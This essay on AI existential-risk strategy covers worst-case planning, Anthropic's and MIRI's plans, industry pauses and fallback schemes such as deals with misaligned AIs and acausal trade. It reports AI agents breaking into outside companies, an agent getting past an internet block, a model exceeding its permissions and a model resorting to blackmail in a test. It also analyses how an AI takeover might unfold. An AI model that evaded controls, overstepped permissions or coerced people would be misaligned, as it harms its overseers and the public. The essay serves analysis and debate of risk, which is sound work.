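A post about worst-case thinking on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, distinguishes several reasons for assuming that things will go badly. One is that an opponent may be trying to make them go badly. If ten people check a hostile AI's proposals for hidden tricks, the AI will look for a trick that all ten miss, so they should expect the worst. Another is that people may concentrate on bad worlds, however likely those worlds are, because that is where their help makes a difference. The post credits Mary Phuong with suggesting that people ask separately when to *believe* that things will go badly and when to *work on* the worlds where they do.

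Since the logistic curve is steepest at 50%, someone who thinks doom is unlikely should work on worlds that are worse than she expects, and a pessimist should work on worlds that are better than he expects. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 95% chance that the problem is very hard and humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival, and a 5% chance that it is moderately hard and survival is 50% likely. Doubling the odds of survival only in the moderate worlds adds 0.83 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, about nine times the 0.09 points gained by doubling them only in the very hard worlds.

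The pessimist who chooses to work on the moderate worlds is acting much as the scheme-holder wants to. But she has multiplied the payoff by the 5% probability, so she would switch projects if a better one came along.

A commenter questioned whether people should target worlds where doom is 50% likely. If everyone else is already working on those worlds, the next person may do more good in a neglected world where doom is 90% likely. Problems may also be easier to solve where doom is only 10% likely. And some work, such as training researchers and building organisations, is useful in more than one of these worlds.

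*Senses of Alignment By Default* recommends focusing on *affectable worlds*, the possibilities in which human choices make the most difference. LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under a rule against AI-assisted writing, but the post's classification of five views on alignment is useful. The views range from the belief that advanced AI will automatically be safe to the belief that only a halt in development could prevent disaster. Affectable worlds lie between these extremes, where alignment needs special effort and that effort can succeed. The post puts their probability a little below 50%, but still favors working on them because normal effort is enough in the easier worlds and alignment work achieves little in the hardest.

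But which worlds are affectable depends on what a person can do. If no technical research would work, a programmer may be unable to help, but a diplomat could still help negotiate a halt. A policy can also help in one world and do harm in another. According to the post, strict limits on AI development, designed for the hardest worlds, might be counterproductive if alignment is tractable.

### Anthropic's bets on three scenarios

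Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) applies this thinking to a whole company. In *optimistic* scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers include misuse and economic disruption. In *intermediate* scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In *pessimistic* scenarios, a system more capable than people cannot be controlled and should not be built.

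Anthropic expected to be most useful in an intermediate scenario, by finding safe training methods and spreading them. In a pessimistic scenario, it would instead gather evidence that the methods don't work and warn the world's institutions so they could prevent the development of dangerous AI. Because it didn't know which scenario was real, it took what it called a portfolio approach, which meant seeking both better safety techniques and better ways to tell how safe a system is.

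Someone who wants to maximise humanity's chance of survival should put each dollar wherever it adds most to that chance. Spreading money across scenarios makes sense if the first dollars spent on a scenario achieve more than later ones, or if spending a little reveals which scenario is real. The comparison with an investor's portfolio is only partly right, because investors spread their money to reduce the risk of losing it all, and that reason doesn't apply here.

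Buying shares in an umbrella company doesn't make it rain, but Anthropic's bets can affect one another, because it builds some of the most powerful AI systems in order to study them. Building them may be essential in an intermediate scenario and very dangerous in a pessimistic one. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off in 2023 and planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. Such a commitment would matter most in a pessimistic scenario, but Anthropic weakened it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

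Anthropic has kept trying to find out which scenario it is in. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its models have no dangerous, coherent goals and only limited misalignment in particular contexts. In April, Anthropic assessed a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Three days later it revised the document to clarify that some statements covered only failures like those already found in that model, not all future alignment risks. The distinction matters because Anthropic had warned in 2023 that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

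The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by how much Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including some alarming facts it could have kept to itself. Anthropic has also tried to make the danger vivid to outsiders. In one well-known test, its model resorted to blackmail in a made-up office scenario. A member of its alignment team said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison 2026).

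### MIRI turns to politics

Yudkowsky's 2022 post forecasts what would happen to such warnings. In his scenario, a researcher detects signs that an AI system may be planning to deceive its makers. Managers ask what they can do, and nobody knows. They carry on because the evidence isn't certain and their competitors are close behind. Yudkowsky added that even if DeepMind and Anthropic did stop, it wouldn't help much, because Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

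He had also been sceptical about public pressure. When someone in the 2021 discussion asked about making the public afraid of this kind of research, he wondered whether that would cause a delay of three months or two years, and what the delay would achieve if everyone died at the end. He feared that officials might use public alarm to argue for building the technology first.

MIRI, which has changed plans repeatedly, was still looking for a better one at that point. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. He then concluded that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It began a new programme of technical research in 2017, but in December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed".

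In 2023 MIRI decided to put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI (2024) gave two reasons. MIRI had become even less hopeful that a technical solution would come in time, partly because the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. The public had also responded to warnings about extinction much better than MIRI had predicted. For example, an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and the majority leader opened a US Senate forum on AI by asking those present for their p(doom).

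MIRI said that its new plan, policy efforts, seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. The scheme-holder doesn't compare their plan with the alternatives in this way.

By May 2024, MIRI (2024) was summing up its objective as "Shut it Down". It wanted major powers to stop the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It also asked governments and companies to build an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt development later if they decided to. An off-switch suits people who expect a chance to halt AI development but can't predict when it will come, because the means would be ready whatever persuaded governments to act.

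Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. She expected more from technical work that would support safety standards and influence AI companies than from hopes of major regulation within one to three years. An outside commenter thought MIRI had given up on the science too early, when perhaps ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to alignment and many of them shared similar assumptions. Physicists similarly spent decades looking for the ether because they assumed absolute rest, until Einstein solved the problem without that assumption.

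A commenter also objected that the campaign could do harm if it succeeded. He put the chance of doom without a pause below 20%, expected AI to be very good for people alive today, and complained that MIRI hadn't made testable predictions that would justify shutting down a whole field.

MIRI was exploring projects in 2024 that included a short book, and Yudkowsky and Soares published one in September 2025. When discussing its fundraiser that year, MIRI (2025) said it intended to try things unlike anything it had done before, and admitted that this made its future projects hard for outsiders to evaluate.

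### Pauses and refusals in 2026

The heads of AI companies grew more willing to talk about danger. In January 2026, *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* in The Irish Times quoted Amodei as saying that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

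Companies then began pausing some of their own work, mostly after things had gone wrong. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Within a week of that date, it began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests, paused some riskier training for several weeks.

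On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Neither man called for the worldwide halt that MIRI wanted. Ten days later, Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5.

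Later that month, an OpenAI agent bypassed a block on internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that the company would stop all other training of its most capable models and all use of them with tools. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal safety tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions.

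Governments did less. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the next exchange would take place no later than November. Such talks could lead to limits on AI but do not impose any. The day after the announcement, Trump said that his country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, 2026) described how far apart he and some industry leaders were.

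### What the slowdown debate means for the advice

Yudkowsky was at least partly too pessimistic about managers. OpenAI stopped valuable work more than once and gave up a release. But he had imagined managers ignoring an ambiguous warning from inside a model, whereas in July OpenAI's managers were responding to a break-in that had already happened. His worry about competitors has held up better. In September, Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta owns the lab Yudkowsky named, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

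The episode gives some support to preparing for luck of an unknown kind. MIRI's opening came from the public and politicians, in whom Yudkowsky had seen little hope in 2021. The secret research team he wanted would have done little to help MIRI use that opening. Two decades of explaining the danger and a willingness to drop a failed plan were more useful. It is much harder to say how far MIRI caused anything that followed. ChatGPT would have alarmed people without MIRI, and OpenAI had its own reasons to stop training after its agents attacked another company.

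Someone listing humanity's outs in 2021 might well have left off an international halt, as Yudkowsky more or less did. This supports the commenters who warned Ladish that people don't know all their outs. General preparation let MIRI notice the opportunity for a halt, but MIRI then had to commit to a specific goal. It did so and organised most of its work around that goal, much as Ladish recommends.

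None of these events shows whether alignment is easy or hard, so Leake's comparison changes little. A slowdown would give researchers more time if alignment is hard, but would mostly delay the benefits of AI if it is easy. Someone weighing the two cases needs a probability for each, which can't be inferred from a company's decision to pause for two weeks. The agents' break-ins are better evidence, though they may reflect careless testing as much as a deep problem with alignment.

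The case can't show that MIRI chose correctly, either. A plan with a 2% chance of success usually fails even when it is the best one available. But someone can still revise the 2% estimate. Suppose the events of September 2026 were three times as likely in worlds heading for an international halt as in other worlds. The chance of a halt would then rise from 2% to about 6%. If the events were equally likely in both, because frightened companies always promise to be careful and then carry on, the chance would stay at 2%. Trump's refusals would lower it again.

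## What can be done for the case in which the main plan fails?

A planner who gives an international halt a 6% chance can put all her effort into raising that chance, or she can also do something that would help if no halt comes. A *failure-conditional strategy* is an act she chooses for the good it would do after the main plan has failed. Lifeboats are an example, because they save lives when a ship sinks but don't help keep it afloat.

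### The value of making failure less bad

Let *q* be the probability that the main plan fails and *G* the gap in value between success and failure. Raising the chance of success by *d* adds *dG* to expected value. Making failure less bad by closing a fraction *k* of the gap adds *qkG*, because the benefit arrives only if the plan fails.

Making failure 1% less bad is worth as much as raising the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points if failure is 90% likely, but only 0.1 points if failure is 10% likely. The choice between these options must account for the cases in which the main plan fails, because one of the options improves those cases.

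How much of the gap between failure and success a fallback closes depends on what the planner values. Suppose an AI takes over and keeps the rest of the universe for itself, but lets everyone on Earth live out their lives. Someone who cares only about people alive today might say that this closes half the gap. If the main plan has a 90% chance of failing, securing this fallback would then be worth as much as raising the plan's chance of success by 45 percentage points. Someone who values a flourishing long-term future a million times as much as all those lives would say that the fallback closes about a millionth of the gap, so securing it would be worth only 0.00009 percentage points.

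*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against Bostrom's principle that altruists who take a long view should focus only on reducing existential risk. That principle would be right if likely futures were all either extremely good or close to worthless. If many likely futures lie in between, a fallback plan has more room to improve the outcome.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

Suppose success is worth 1, extinction 0 and a future full of suffering −5. If failure is 90% likely and one failure in 50 leads to the suffering, reducing that to one in 100 is worth about as much as raising the chance of success by four percentage points.

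Such a future could come from an AI that wants to frustrate other people's aims, or from threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the ability to make binding commitments makes an AI easier to trust, but also makes extortion easier, because the AI can commit to carrying out a threat.

One precaution is to avoid training AI systems only on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, since such training may encourage spite. Another is to give an AI a *surrogate goal*, an extra aim that nobody else cares about, such as keeping some worthless object intact. Someone who wants to extort concessions can then threaten the object instead of people, and if bargaining fails, only the object is harmed. This works only if the threatener believes that the AI has the new goal and will keep it.

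### AI systems that spare people

An AI could kill people without hating them. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a powerful AI would want the sun's energy, and that the Earth would freeze once the AI enclosed the sun to collect it.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a very weak motive to spare people might be enough. The notes give an 85% chance that an AI would have such a motive, either because it cares slightly about people or because someone else would reward it for sparing them. After allowing for motives that prove too weak and for deaths during the takeover, the notes estimate that a takeover would kill about half of all people and has a 25% chance of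 causing extinction.

These are rough guesses. One commenter accepted the reasoning but put the chance that training would leave an AI with the right preferences at only 1%, the chance of trade with humans in other possible worlds at another 1%, and the chance of trade with aliens at 5–10%. Redwood Research doubts that such disagreements should change what people do, since humanity would lose control of its future either way. That makes sense for someone who thinks most of what is at stake lies in the distant future, but less for a parent who mainly wants her children to live.

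Researchers could try to improve the odds that a model would still care about people if they lost control of it. They could study how training data and methods shape a model's dispositions, then train several models under different conditions and release the one that seems most concerned for people. It would be hard to know whether that concern would last after people lost control, because nobody can safely test a model in that situation.

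The commenter also thought that developers who could instil this concern would probably have prevented the takeover in the first place. So the planner should estimate the chance that a technique works *given that alignment has failed*. If it would work in 30% of all worlds but only 5% of those where alignment has failed, the planner should use 5%. But some traits may be easier to instil than others. For example, a capable AI might resist all attempts to correct it and still lack spite.

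### Deals with an AI that has something to lose

*Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AIs, gives the example of an AI that has a 99.9% chance of taking over by force and offers to leave humanity 0.1% of the reachable universe in return for the rest. In expected resources, the offer is no better than fighting, which gives humanity a 0.1% chance of keeping everything. But it is better for people who want to stay alive, because they avoid a war and 0.1% of the universe is far more than they need.

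Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when an AI with no concern for people would make such a deal. The largest share of resources it would give up is:

1 − *θ* + *γ*

*θ* is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help, and *γ* is the damage people could do if talks failed, as a fraction of that output. Suppose AI has made resources ten times as productive, so people need 10% of them to live as well as before. An AI that could produce 80% of its full output alone would give people up to 20%, so a deal is possible. If it could produce 95% alone, it would give at most 5%, which is too little. If people could also do damage worth 7% of its output, the limit would rise to 12%, and a deal would be possible again. But the same damage is a smaller fraction of a more capable AI's output, so people lose leverage as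 AI improves.

Threats of punishment have to be believable too. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), an AI that wants zinc can buy it or steal it. The AI buys only if it expects people to punish theft, and they will punish it only if doing so leaves them better off than accepting the loss. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, published on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its promises, so it would have no practical reason to keep them.

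Deals therefore look most promising with weaker systems. *How to Count AIs* (2026) supports legal entities through which AIs could hold property, which would give courts something to confiscate. An AI might use the property to fund a later betrayal. The article answers that a misaligned AI would seek resources anyway, in less visible ways, but legal ownership could still let it gather more of them.

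### Bargains between possible worlds

Once an AI has taken over, people on Earth have nothing left to offer it. *Even if we lose, we win* suggests that help could come from worlds where alignment succeeded. This relies on *acausal trade*, in which parties who can't communicate or affect each other keep their sides of a bargain because each has worked out what the other would do.

Alice and Bob each have $10, and a fair coin decides which one gets another $10. Both value money by its logarithm, so each extra dollar matters less than the last. The gamble is worth as much to each as a certain $14.14. If they agree that the winner will pay the loser $5, each is certain to have $15. Once the coin has landed, the winner would rather keep the $5. But if Alice and Bob are programs that can read each other's code, each can be built to pay only if the other would have paid.

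Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI that shares human values and a 90% chance of one that wants paperclips. Under the bargain, whichever AI exists spends 10% of the universe on what people want and 90% on paperclips. If the value each side gets is the square root of its share, the bargain raises the expected value for humans from 0.10 to 0.32 and for the paperclip-maker from 0.90 to 0.95. If the paperclip-maker values every paperclip equally, it gains nothing and has no reason to take part.

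The proposal also needs AIs that can predict each other accurately and that follow a decision theory under which they would honour such bargains. There must also be more worlds with AIs that share human values than with AIs that have the opposite values. The author was only about 50% confident in the proposal. One commenter feared that AIs with better decision theories would exploit the others by committing first. Another pointed out that successful worlds lose as much of the universe as failed ones gain. The author agreed, and compared the bargain to insurance, which costs money on average but can still be worth buying.

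Even if the forecast chance of success is 10%, far fewer than one world in ten might succeed, because researchers might make the same fatal mistake in nearly every world. Almost nobody would then be left to spend resources on the worlds that fail. Soares suggests that success might require 75 independent coin tosses to land the right way, a chance of about one in 40 billion trillion. In that case, the survivors' resources would hardly be enough to buy the failed worlds a single star.

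*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a version that works even if the AI values every planet equally. A successful civilisation would run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. If a simulated AI took over and spared its humans, the civilisation would give it ten real planets. An AI that takes over our world couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations. It would give up one planet by sparing humans in the real world and gain ten by sparing them in a simulation, so it should spare them if it thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation is above one in eleven.

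Matolcsi replies to Soares that the bargain depends only on whether some civilisation much like ours succeeds, not on humanity's chances from today's position. That civilisation could make up for long odds by running more simulations or offering more planets. It might have to offer a lot more, because sparing people could delay the AI's expansion into space, and Matolcsi cites an estimate that each year of delay loses a five-billionth of the reachable universe. The AI might also dismiss the argument, or kill billions of people while taking over.

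### Bostrom's "Hail Mary"

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) looked for a goal that would be easier to program than human values and still lead to a tolerable outcome. He proposed giving an AI an additional desire that other superintelligences, far away in the universe or beyond it, make "cookies", which might be particular small data files. The other superintelligences could make a cookie using almost no resources, and in return our AI would give them some influence over what it does. If some of them cared about the species that build AIs, they might use that influence to help people.

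His formula for the AI's total utility is, leaving out a tiny correction:

*U* = *U*₁(1 + *γU*₂)

*U*₁ is the value of the AI's main goal, such as paperclips, and *U*₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that make a cookie. The weight *γ* is unrelated to Mohseni's. Bostrom supposes that the AI controls 100 billion galaxies and that *γ* is 0.1, and says it would give up a billion galaxies to raise *U*₂ by one percentage point. His formula actually gives about 100 million (0.1 × 0.01 × 100 billion). If aliens capture 1% of that, 1% of those aliens have any human-friendly values, and those values have 1% of the influence within that group, people get about 100 galaxies rather than Bostrom's thousand, which would still be plenty.

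The design is harder than the arithmetic. Alien AIs must be able to guess the recipe, but less advanced civilisations must not find it by accident. If the AI counts the fraction of all superintelligences that make cookies, aliens can gain influence by copying themselves, so Bostrom would count only those that arose independently. The AI might also refuse to give anything in return if aliens will make its cookies anyway because of demand from other buyers.

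Bostrom regarded his Hail Mary approach as a second-best option in case nobody could program better values in time. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found the name confusing, because a Hail Mary pass in American football is a desperate throw for a big gain, whereas Bostrom hoped for a good chance of a small gain. But that chance depends on alien AIs existing, caring about people and trading as he expects.

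### What fallback plans can cost

Suppose the main plan has a 10% chance of success, and work on a fallback would make failure 1% less bad but take effort away from the main plan. The fallback is worth working on only if the main plan's chance of success stays above about 9.1%. Hoping that failure will be mild can also make people careless. *Even if we lose, we win* raises the possibility that speeding up AI development might be good, though much more tentatively than it makes its other claims, and still describes alignment as probably the better thing to work on.

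A fallback can be worth funding even if it will probably fail. If the main plan has a 90% chance of failing, a fallback that would then have a 1% chance of recovering half the lost value is worth as much as raising the main plan's chance of success by 0.45 percentage points. Paying an AI to spare people is worth much less if the AI would probably spare them anyway.

People also disagree about which failures are worse. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* predicts that AI systems will have better values than an average person, but with much less certainty about what those values will be. Seizing power is evidence of bad values, and because AI values could vary widely, an AI that seized power might still be worse than a human who did. The disagreement matters in practice because strict human control over AI makes an AI takeover less likely but could help a small group of people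 take over.

### Saving, study and children

People who expect doom face a similar problem in reverse when deciding whether to save for a pension, which is useful only if humanity survives. Soares, for example, had not paid into his retirement account for ten years as of October 2026.

Suppose someone expects to work for 40 years and be retired for 20. She values spending by its logarithm, earns no interest, and thinks doom, if it comes, will come on the day she retires. She should save a third of her income if she is sure of surviving, 20% if doom is 50% likely, and nearly 5% if it is 90% likely. She should save even in the last case because she would have so little money if she survived that each dollar would be worth a lot to her.

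If she expects doom within ten years or not at all, she can save less now and catch up later. To make up for skipping ten years of $5,000 contributions, at 4% interest, she would have to save about $3,800 more a year for the following 25 years. But savings could be especially valuable if she survives. Mohseni cites economists who expect wages to fall to the cost of computing once machines can do every job, and Robin Hanson's view that people could then live on income from what they own. Keeping some savings hedges against that and helps in an ordinary emergency. If she runs up debts she never expects to repay and doom doesn't come, they could ruin her.

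Whether a long course of study is worthwhile depends on the same kind of forecast. Suppose a five-year degree costs $20,000 a year and then adds $10,000 a year to the student's income for 30 years. Ignoring interest, if the chance of doom is 1% a year, the expected cost is $97,000 and the expected return is $245,000. The degree stops being worth the money when the chance of doom reaches about 7% a year, or 52% over a decade. Someone who is unsure could choose a programme that awards a useful qualification after two years, or a subject they would enjoy studying anyway.

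No calculation like this can settle whether to have children, because two people with the same forecast may disagree about whether a happy life that ends early is worth starting. Waiting for a clearer forecast carries little risk at 25, but at 41 it may mean never having a child, a loss that, unlike missed pension payments, can be impossible to make up later. Freezing eggs or embryos keeps the option open for longer but doesn't guarantee a birth.

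## How much is a very small reduction in risk worth?

One person's work is unlikely to change the chance of an AI catastrophe enough to make a noticeable difference to their own future. A whole career in AI safety might lower it by one in ten million. But that reduction would apply to everyone on Earth, so the career could still do more good than most others.

### Counting only people alive today

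About 8 billion people are alive, so cutting the chance of extinction by one in ten million saves 800 lives in expectation. The 800 is an average over a one in ten million chance of saving everyone and a near certainty of saving no one.

GiveWell's top charities save a life for roughly $4,000, so saving 800 people through them would cost about $3.2 million. The safety work is the better buy if it costs less than that. The threshold drops to about $2.1 million if we count years of life instead of lives, and assume that the average person has 40 years left while the charities mostly save children with 60 years ahead of them.

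Safety work isn't automatically cheaper by this comparison. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (Thorstad, 2025) quotes Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. At exactly that chance, the money would save 80,000 present lives in expectation, or one for every $12,500. That is about three times GiveWell's cost per life saved, though Greaves and MacAskill offer the probability only as a lower bound.

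In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) also bases his case on existing lives, but values each at about $10 million, as American policymakers do. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) compares this with the country's annual output of about $86,000 per person. Over two decades, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, and Jones suggests that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified. If the spending removed only a tenth of the risk, it would be worth a tenth as much. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) gives Jones's overall range as 1% to 8% of GDP.

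A commenter on that post objected that GiveWell's charities can save a life for about 1/2,000 of $10 million. At that price, $5,000 a life, removing a 1% risk of death for everyone on Earth would be worth $400 billion, or $50 a person. But Jones calculates what the citizens of a rich country should pay for their own safety, whereas the commenter is considering a donor who could save anyone in the world.

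### One person's share

Estimates of what one person can achieve often start with the effect of the whole field. Suppose 3,000 people together raise humanity's chance of survival by three percentage points. The average contribution is then 0.03 ÷ 3,000, or one in 100,000, which is worth the lives of 80,000 people alive today.

Someone deciding whether to work on AI safety needs to know how much one more person would reduce the risk. This is usually less than the average reduction per person, because the first people to arrive take the most promising projects. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* made this point about an estimate that had divided the field's effect by its headcount. The chance that 500 people avert disaster is probably a lot more than half the chance that 1,000 people do.

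If each doubling of the workforce from one person to 3,000 reduced the risk by the same amount, the next person would reduce it by about one in 800,000, an eighth of the average per person. That is still worth 10,000 present lives in expectation. If someone nearly as good would otherwise have taken the job, and the newcomer adds only 30% of what she appears to, her contribution falls to about one in 2.7 million. The next person's contribution can also be larger than the average, for instance when a team needs one more engineer to run an experiment at all.

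### Work that might do harm

The calculations so far assume that safety work makes things safer. Suppose instead that a project has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing the same amount of harm. Its expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of what it would be if it were certain to help, so a share of one in 100,000 becomes one in 500,000. If the harm would be twice as large as the help, the expected value is negative (0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2).

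Someone who could find out in advance whether the project would turn out well or badly would drop it in the bad case and keep the full 0.6. That is three times the value of going ahead without knowing, so it could easily be worth taking a few months to find out.

Commenters on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026) thought the biggest omission from its calculation was the chance that safety work does harm. One believed that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. He advised people not to start a career in the field until they could explain how earlier work had backfired and how theirs would avoid this. Another argued that even useless work is harmful because it distracts people. A third pointed to the default settings of a model by the research group Rethink Priorities, which give a small AI safety project a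 96.4% chance of no effect and a 70% chance that any effect it does have is good. If the good and bad effects were the same size, the project's expected value would be 40% as high as if every effect were good.

### Published estimates for AI safety work

Few people publish estimates of this kind. A commenter on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* suggests that large funders have little reason to expose their analyses to criticism because they will get their money either way, and that criticising people in such a close-knit field takes a thick skin. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) published some old work on how cost-effective a project should be to deserve funding, but doubted he would bother to do it again, given how funding institutions behave.

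*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, from April 2026, contains two estimates that differ by a factor of about 25,000:

| | Low estimate | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the field reduces the risk | 1% | 50% |
| Size of the reduction | 1 percentage point | 5 percentage points |
| Number of researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Years of research | 20 | 5 |
| Average share of one researcher | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
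| Work needed to save one life | 1 year | 5 minutes |

The low estimate counts only people alive now and assumes that extinction would come in 30 years, when most of them would have few years left. On those assumptions, a year of research does slightly less good than giving £3,000 to an effective charity. The median estimate assumes extinction in ten years and also counts people born before then. Both estimates are averages across researchers, so a newcomer's contribution would probably be smaller. The post's author also expects some researchers' work to be harmful, but notes that people disagree about whose work that is.

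*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, from the same month, is by a first-year university student choosing a career. The student put the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.75% and assumed that each doubling of all the research ever done would cut that risk by 5%. By the student's estimates, someone graduating in 2029 would have 3.6 years before human-level AI arrived, and would add 1.7 years' worth of average research to a total of 15,000 years. The student multiplied the result by 30% to allow for replaceability, and assumed that 90 billion present and future people were at stake. This valued the career at $13.6 million, and matching it would take donations of about $5.1 million a year to GiveWell. Multiplying the listed inputs together at the margin gives only about half the $13.6 million.

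The student had attributed the 0.75% to a forecasting group called Samotsvety. In May, a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group's actual figure was 25%. With everything else unchanged, that would multiply the answer by about 33, to around $170 million a year. The student corrected the error, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

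The assumed 5% for each doubling is a bigger problem than the mistake, because the student took it from a forum comment and nobody has measured it. These estimates are useful mainly for finding which inputs would change the decision if they were different. They don't justify choosing a $5 million option over a $3 million one.

### Hits-based giving

In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy used the term *hits-based giving* to describe its willingness to fund projects that would mostly fail, as long as the occasional success was large enough to make up for the failures. Venture capitalists approach start-ups similarly. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $1 million, each with an independent 2% chance of doing $200 million worth of good. Most of the grants will probably achieve nothing, but each has an expected value of $4 million, and there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds.

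That 87% holds only if the projects fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that they all depend on alignment being easier than it looks, which has a 20% chance, and that each would then have a 10% chance of working. Each grant still has a 2% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now only 20%. This shared dependence wouldn't matter if every success did another $200 million of good. But if a single success would save humanity, a second adds nothing, so the funder should pay a lot for projects that don't depend on the same assumption. A safety funder also learns more slowly than a venture capitalist, who can see which companies made money.

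Someone who spends 40 years on four such projects has a 92% chance of seeing all of them fail. This is no objection for humanity as a whole, since thousands of other people are trying their own projects and her career is like one grant in a large portfolio. But the funder loses 1% of its budget when a grant fails, while she loses ten years. She also has to earn a living, and she can't move half of her career to a better project when one turns up. She can, however, copy the funder's habit of starting small, for example by trying the work for three months before leaving her job.

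### Counting future people

Most of the people who could ever live haven't been born yet. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, a paper from 2013, worked out what small reductions in risk are worth if their lives count as much as ours. (Existential risk covers extinction and anything else that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.)

He starts with a case he considers conservative, in which a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 100 million (10⁸) lives in expectation. Counting only people alive today, the same cut would save 80.

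His larger figure assumes that future minds will mostly run on computers spread across the reachable universe, which would allow at least 10⁵² lives. He gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being right, which leaves an expected 10⁵⁰ lives. He then says that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives.

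Bostrom's arithmetic is wrong. The reduction in risk is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰, and 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ is 10³⁰. A reader got the same answer in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, and another confirmed it. Bostrom had understated his result by a factor of ten billion, an error that is hard to notice with numbers this large but doesn't affect his conclusion.

### Thorstad's three mistakes

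In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023; final version in *Ethics*, 2024), Thorstad argues that calculations like Bostrom's omit factors that would make their results far smaller. The paper builds on his model of risk that recurs every century.

If the risk of extinction is *r* in each century, the chance of extinction within *N* centuries is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ. Bostrom's billion years are ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need a risk of no more than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many people who study these dangers put the risk this century at 15% to 20%. So the cut in total risk that Bostrom presents as tiny would require an enormous cut in the risk of every century, and nobody alive can influence most of those centuries.

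In the forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Toby Ord replied that safety work today doesn't have to cause that fall in risk, as long as there is some chance that the risk will fall anyway if humanity survives until then. He cites the nautilus family, which has lasted 500 million years, as evidence that such low levels of risk are possible.

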